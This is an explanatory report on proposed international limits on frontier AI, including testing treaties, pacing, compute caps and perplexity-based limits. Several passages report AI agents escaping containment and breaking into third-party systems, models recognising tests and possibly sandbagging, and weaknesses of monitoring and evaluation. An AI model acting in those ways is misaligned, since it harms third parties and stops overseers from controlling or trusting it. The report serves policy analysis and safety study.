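# International agreements to limit frontier AI development, from mandatory safety testing to not building AGI

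## What would an international limit on frontier AI restrict, and why is one proposed?

An international limit on frontier AI is an agreement between states to restrict how far, how fast or under what conditions developers may build the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a duty to report accidents to a ban on building machines far more intelligent than humans. As of December 2026, no binding agreement of this kind exists, though the United States and China have opened a dialogue on advanced AI.

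### What a limit would act on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer. The frontier may reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. There is no agreed test for either, so both terms are awkward to use in a legal text.

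The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no size threshold. This definition closely tracks the danger, but a regulator can apply it with confidence only once a model exists. Most proposals for international rules therefore start from training compute, which officials can count beforehand. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

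*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to AI progress. More compute allows developers to train larger models on larger datasets. Algorithms determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and data is the text, images and synthetic material from which a model learns. All three inputs have grown exponentially. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six a year, and datasets have grown about 2.5-fold.

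Efficiency multiplies the effect of compute, so a rule that limits only compute weakens as efficiency improves. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a fixed compute ceiling would gradually permit models it once prohibited. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A count of training operations captures less of these gains. Limiting training compute is still attractive in practice because a frontier training run already costs roughly $500 million in computing, so few organisations can attempt one and few developers would need monitoring.

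### The options, from mildest to strictest

Governments could restrict different parts of this process. The table lists six options in rough order of strictness. The dangerous-capability evaluations in the second row test whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

| Option | What it restricts | What triggers the restriction |
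|---|---|---|
| Incident notification and transparency | Secrecy: developers or states must share information, but may build what they like | A serious incident, or the start of a large training run |
| Mandatory testing | Release or further development of a model until it passes dangerous-capability evaluations | A model crosses a compute or capability threshold |
| Pacing | The speed at which capability grows, for example through waiting periods between generations of models | Each agreed step in capability |
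| Compute cap | Any training run above an agreed number of FLOP | The planned size of the run |
| Temporary halt | All work that advances frontier capability, for a fixed time | An agreed date, or a warning sign such as a failed test |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Building AGI or superintelligence, and research that leads there | Entry into force; the ban ends only when the parties agree that the conditions hold |

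The order is rough because the strictness of a cap depends on where it is set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. One of them, by Tolga Bilge, would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs have probably already used more than four times that much, so the cap would forbid companies to repeat work they have done, while a temporary halt would only keep them at their current level.

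These options can be combined. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require audits of any model above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause the model's development if the risk is unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built by present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted an agreement that combines a compute cap with a ban on some research. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the United States and China reaching such an agreement in stages, beginning with limited transparency, followed by advance notice of major training runs, and only later limits that each can verify.

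### The risks behind the proposals, and the case against them

Three worries motivate limits. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not capable of this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability. By September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had cited internal AI models that escaped containment and hacked third parties. Those incidents were much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but they show that models can cause harm before their developers release them.

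Misuse is the better documented danger. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The World Internet Conference places misuse among the most pressing current concerns. It says catastrophic risks could be far-reaching, but that the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a means of shutdown. This proposal is near the milder end of the table.

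The third worry is conflict between states. An essay in Lawfare (2025) describes a race whose participants think the winner will dominate the world militarily, and in which the loser could be annihilated if war broke out. A government that believes this has a reason to act before its rival wins. MIRI expects that some states would consider military action against a project close to superintelligence, and offers its draft partly to avoid that.

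These worries call for different rules. Much misuse depends on who has access to a model, so testing and safeguards before release partly address it. Loss of control could begin during development, before a rule about release would apply. Instability depends on what each side believes about the other, so a rule that binds only one side would not resolve it.

Critics of limits argue that the dangers are overstated, or that the best protection is to stay ahead. The first argument has some support, because much of what researchers know about future risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. AI capabilities could also stall without a limit, as they do in one of their report's scenarios for 2030. A strict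 limit would then have delayed useful work in medicine and science for little gain.

The argument for staying ahead is that if AI will decide economic and military power, a responsible country is safer in the lead, because it can build defences before rivals can attack. This is a serious answer to misuse by an adversary but a much weaker one to loss of control, since the leader's own system may be the one that escapes. Being ahead helps prevent loss of control only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety, and the fear of falling behind discourages that.

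### Why the question became urgent in 2026

If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, a process often called an intelligence explosion. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) lists preventing one first among the uses of a slowdown checked by inspections. The idea that AI would speed up AI research was mostly theoretical for years, but in 2026 AI companies began to publish measurements of this effect.

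On 18 November OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, contribute to its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Performance also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for checking training runs and a failure rate of 75% for complex coding on the software that runs models.

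The evaluation group METR tried to measure how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, figures on compute and staffing, and interviews. They found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and that the 1.9 estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

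A 1.9-fold pace is a large change, but it is lower than staff impressions would suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll in which the median respondent among 130 research employees estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. Research also depends on computing time and slow experiments, so it does not speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity.

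Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had said that its timelines had hardly moved, and its most bullish member had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

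Such a sharp revision deserves some caution. The largest single influence on it was METR's redacted report. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer, and they could not firmly say where the model went wrong. Their various methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and even the latest leaves little time to negotiate an agreement from scratch. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Some of the same concern has come from inside the industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

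### Why national rules may not be enough

Many researchers think it is not enough for each country to regulate the developers on its own territory, and Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons why. First, AI chips come from a global supply chain, so checking who has them and how they are used takes international cooperation. Second, the harms cross borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the model can be copied anywhere and nobody can recall it. Third, competing states may neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

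Competition is the hardest of these to address domestically. MIRI calls the race a coordination problem. No state gains from a superintelligence that escapes control, but each wants the benefits of capable AI and fears being the only one to hold back. If two rival states both prefer mutual restraint, each needs assurance that the other is holding back too. But if one would rather race regardless of what the other does, an agreement must also make racing less attractive or restraint more rewarding.

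*America First*, an essay of August 2026, disputes the premise that a limit must be international. It argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. If China is well behind, an American law could gain time without negotiation. How much time depends on the size of the lead and how well American companies guard it. The AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, stresses how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power. Acting alone could work for a while, but the American lead would shrink with each month of restraint.

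### Treaties, political agreements and parallel laws

States can coordinate through several legal forms. A treaty binds its parties under international law and can set up inspections, procedures for disputes and terms of withdrawal. A political agreement is a public promise without legal force, which leaders can make or abandon quickly. One example is the declaration that governments issued after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which recognised that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI but did not oblige anyone to address them.

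Parallel national laws need no international agreement. Each country passes similar rules for its own reasons, perhaps after its experts have consulted those of other countries. Some such rules already exist. China requires developers to register and test models, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that its regulations have not dramatically slowed innovation. The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. He could do so without breaking a promise to any other country. Parallel laws also leave gaps. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, which is the mildest measure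 in the table.

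## What would an agreement on mandatory safety testing require?

Mandatory testing would let developers build more capable models as long as independent examiners found the risks acceptable. Negotiators would have to agree on which models must be tested, when examiners get access to them, what the examiners test, and which results would stop development. Scholefield and colleagues recommend one detailed version, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

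### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would apply to every model whose training takes more than a set amount of compute, whether a company or a government builds it and whether its purpose is civilian or military. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, would choose the threshold, decide how to count compute, and revise both over time. They could add other criteria, because compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could work only if the United States and China both joined.

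A developer above the threshold would face audits of its models, its security and its management. Model audits combine dangerous-capability evaluations with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Institutes or other public bodies would do part of this work. They would test models during development, at intervals the institutes approve, so that they could find problems before a model was finished.

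Security auditors would check how well the developer protects its weights, source code and training data. The model tests depend on this security, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards that the examiners relied on. Governance auditors would review how the developer assesses risks and prepares for emergencies, and whether it has what the nuclear industry calls a safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges safety culture by visiting plants, reading their procedures and interviewing staff. Scholefield and colleagues would let accredited private firms audit security and governance, since other high-risk industries already have standards for these audits.

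If an institute concludes that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must make sure its development pauses. Experts would judge the risk and governments would order the pause, which is sensible because only a government can compel a company. The arrangement could still fail when the model belongs to the government's own military, or to a company the government is counting on to beat a rival.

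The outline does not settle whether a developer may continue if the institutes are unsure whether its model poses an unacceptable risk, which could easily happen. It requires the institutes to be convinced that the model does not pose such a risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer must pause only once the institutes determine that the model does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes.

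### When examiners could step in, and what they would do

Before training begins, there is no model to test, but examiners can check the planned compute, the developer's security and its emergency procedures, and refuse permission to train if these are unsatisfactory. During training, they can test intermediate versions. After training, they can intervene before the developer starts using the model internally and again before it releases the model to customers.

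A rule that applied only at release would address much misuse, but it would come late for loss of control, because companies can use models internally before releasing them. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review that the company conducts before internal use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

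A testing agreement would need containment rules for testers, because the tests themselves can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, so public testers make these mistakes too.

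To evaluate a dangerous capability, testers pick a harm, work out which abilities a model would need to cause it, and give the model tasks that require them. Toby Shevlane and others list hacking, deception, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development and the ability to spread copies of itself among a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. How much testers can learn depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they see only its outputs, as an ordinary user would. White-box access lets them study its internal workings and train it further, which makes it harder for the model to conceal an ability. Scholefield and colleagues would give public examiners at least partial white-box access.

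### What earlier proposals agree on and dispute

Under most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, governments would revise the compute threshold as algorithms improve. Many would also require strong security and make further development or release depend on test results. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and others 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. Any of these would cover today's largest models, but the lowest would give examiners far more models to test.

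Proposals also differ on how often to revise it. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest it may need revising every couple of months. Algorithms improve quickly enough that, with yearly reviews, it would be well out of date by each meeting.

Some proposals would let only a shared international laboratory train models above a second, higher threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for it. Their position seems right if the worry is loss of control, since shared ownership would not make a model easier to contain.

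The deepest disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make the developer provide evidence of safety, as many high-risk industries do. The US nuclear regulator has set a goal that the chance of damage to a reactor's core stay below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they understand how reactors fail. Miotti and Wasil would ideally have AI developers show how their systems reach conclusions, but they accept that nobody can yet do this.

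A possible compromise is a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer lists the hazards, describes how each could lead to harm and gives evidence that its precautions keep the risk below a limit. The evidence could be test results at first and mathematical proofs later, if researchers find them. The developer carries the burden of proof, but the regulator doesn't have to prescribe a method that may soon be out of date.

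The same uncertainty affects the choice of legal form. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad duties and then add detailed protocols. States could commit to testing in the convention and specify the tests in a protocol, which they can amend more easily.

### Laws that an agreement could build on

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers can run the evaluations themselves, though the EU's AI Office may conduct its own. The Act also allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model on the European market, but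 not to stop a company training it elsewhere.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish their safety procedures, report on each new model before releasing it and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires an outside test or lets officials block a model.

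Anthropic supported both laws, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

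Amodei's proposal would go much further than existing American law, but the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Unlike a prototype aircraft kept in its hangar, an AI model can do harm before its release by acting on real computers, as Anthropic's own incidents show. Controlling only the release of models would therefore miss some of the danger that Amodei wants to address. He also wrote that models might soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, and would then need stricter rules. He has since called for slower development as well.

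A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress drew sharper criticism after it leaked. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), critics said the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. If the critics are right, the bill could have left the United States with little more power to stop a model than it has now.

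The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In September, President Trump published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In August, the administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the administration had not released the text, which makes it hard for other governments to match their rules to the framework.

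| Rule | Models covered | Who tests | What officials can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (proposed) | Above a compute threshold that safety institutes would set | Public bodies, with private auditors for security and governance | Further development |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Above a compute threshold | A government agency or authorised private testers | Release |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to include models above 10^25 FLOP | The developer; the AI Office may also test | Supply in the EU |
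| California and New York laws | Above 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Nothing, though the states can seek fines for violations |
| White House accord | Those of companies that signed | The companies, under their own controls and audits | Nothing |

China already has testing rules, so both essential parties accept some form of testing. But neither the accord nor the state laws would give a foreign government much assurance, because they let the developer judge the risk.

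### Could the safety institutes trust one another?

By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them. The British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These joint tests show that close allies can share the work, but they are weak evidence of how rivals would manage.

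An institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. The American institute would then examine American models, and a Chinese body would examine Chinese ones. Each would have to accept the other's results, so it would want to know whether the other was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if the request changed no test results, a rival government could suspect that the White House would overlook a danger to stay ahead, and American companies could suspect that it would favour some of them over others.

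Sharing the evidence would let other institutes check the reasoning for themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that competitors could learn from one another's safety work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. But companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The reasons for secrecy would be even stronger under a treaty, because the evidence might have to go to a rival state.

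### Why a good result may not show that a model is safe

Righetti points out that simple capability tests are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at confirming them. A model that can't answer basic questions about dangerous biology probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them well still may not be able to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Frontier models now solve many of the simple tests they once failed, so those tests can no longer rule out the danger.

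METR has run into this problem repeatedly. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

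By September, the evaluators depended even more on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and what METR already knew about earlier models. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. None of this suggests that Anthropic misled anyone, but as independent tests become less informative, evaluators have to rely more on information from the company they are evaluating.

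In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's broader claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

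The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Even so, the conclusion is worrying for a testing regime, because limited capability gives less reason for confidence as models improve. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, a company could apply the same methods to a much more dangerous model and again report a low risk.

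A fuller review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but could not settle the question even with unusually good access. Under a treaty, whether a model had crossed a threshold could decide whether work on it continued.

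A model that recognises a test might act more safely than it would in real use, or it might hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind would not expose the problem if the model recognised them too. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

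A model's score on a safety test may depend heavily on whether it understands what is being tested. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an account by the consultancy SEIKOURI of a recent OpenAI experiment, reports that telling GPT-6.1 Sol what a safety test was checking could move its score by 74 points. Clearer instructions can improve an honest performance, so this does not show that the model was hiding anything. But a regulator who saw only one of those scores could draw the wrong conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

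### What imperfect tests can still do

An examiner who can't prove that a model is safe may still find that it is dangerous, or that its developer has missed something. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents while gathering records to share with METR, after its own search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched 481 million and found no other case as serious. Preparing a formal report can also reveal problems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

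Outside reviewers can also challenge a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". Anthropic prepared changes, and METR reviewed the report again. Anthropic cooperated throughout, so these cases may overstate what examiners would find at a company that was trying to conceal a problem. A less willing company can currently avoid testing, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

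Supporters of testing also argue that it would build institutions that governments will need if they later want stricter rules. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956 and widened its mandate under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An agency that already had trained inspectors, access to developers and a record of incidents could likewise begin overseeing a compute cap or a halt much sooner than a new agency could. But testing could delay stricter rules if politicians took a good result as proof that a model was safe.

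The protection a testing agreement gave would depend heavily on what it required when the evidence was inconclusive. If doubt were enough to stop a developer, METR's failure to find an upper limit in June could have held back Mythos 5, and the testing rule would work much like a halt. If developers could continue until someone proved a danger, the rule might not have stopped any of the models described here, since METR never judged the risk to be high.

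If a test result were inconclusive, governments could allow further tests and closely monitored internal use, but not public release or the training of a more capable successor. States would need to agree on this before a valuable model was waiting for approval. They could also pay their institutes to build harder tests in advance, so that fewer results were inconclusive.

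## What would it mean to slow development to an agreed pace?

Under an agreed pace, developers would keep building more capable models, but more slowly than competition would otherwise drive them to. Pacing would slow every developer it covers, even if nobody had shown that any model was dangerous, whereas a testing rule restrains a developer when examiners object to a particular model. That makes pacing attractive when test results are inconclusive, and it is less drastic than a halt.

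### What an agreement could slow

Negotiators would have to choose what to limit. The simplest option is to set a minimum time between models, since a company can wait before training the next one. They could also restrict how soon a new model may help with AI research, which would weaken the feedback loop in which each generation speeds up work on its successor. They could limit the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. Or they could agree on a measured level of capability that no developer may exceed until certain conditions are met.

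Nearly all of these limits create an overhang, which is progress that a company has made, or could make quickly, but is not yet using. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the term this way.

| What the rule limits | Example | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the next training run | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Better training methods |
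| The use of new models in AI research | Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Capable models that cannot yet help with research |
| The share of compute for capability research | Caps favoured by the AI Futures Project | Chips that a company could switch back to capability research |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's proposed limit on how well models predict text | Better algorithms that no company may yet use to the full |

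A company could quickly make up lost progress if the limit ended suddenly or if the company broke it. Thieves could also take unused methods to a rival. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good. Governments could reduce the burst by lifting the limit gradually.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Simon Willison's weblog, it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz noted when endorsing the request in *Frontier Lab Employee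 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. According to the letter, companies wanted outside help because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The request became more pressing over the summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

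In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the same incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

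His essay set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

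*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier more generally. The government would be able to block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. This goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which concentrated on release.

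The speed limit is the most specific part. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei chose a waiting period because AI can contribute to research to very different degrees, from writing code that filters data, which companies have used models to do for years, to designing its own successor without any human understanding the result. The wait would give researchers time to study each model before it contributes to the next.

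Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise to keep each new frontier model out of capability research for its first 14 days. The company also delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, a delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal on the same day, 30 November. They wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Reece observes that Amodei worries mostly about how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman about how much smarter than people it becomes. A waiting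 period would eventually permit any level of capability, while a capability limit could hold indefinitely if nobody developed adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did suggest a way to measure capability, one Pachocki had proposed a week earlier.

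### Measuring capability by perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's abilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. The model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its score depends on the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

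If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. For a text of two tokens, with probabilities of one half and one quarter, the perplexity is 1/√(1/2 × 1/4), or about 2.8. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, so a perplexity of 2 becomes a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

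That is close to the range that interests Pachocki. According to the summary of his figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, though he does not know what they will be.

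He therefore proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. The first treats it as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2, a much better score for an equally good prediction. A fairly simple solution is to score models per character on a shared set of texts,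 which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble.

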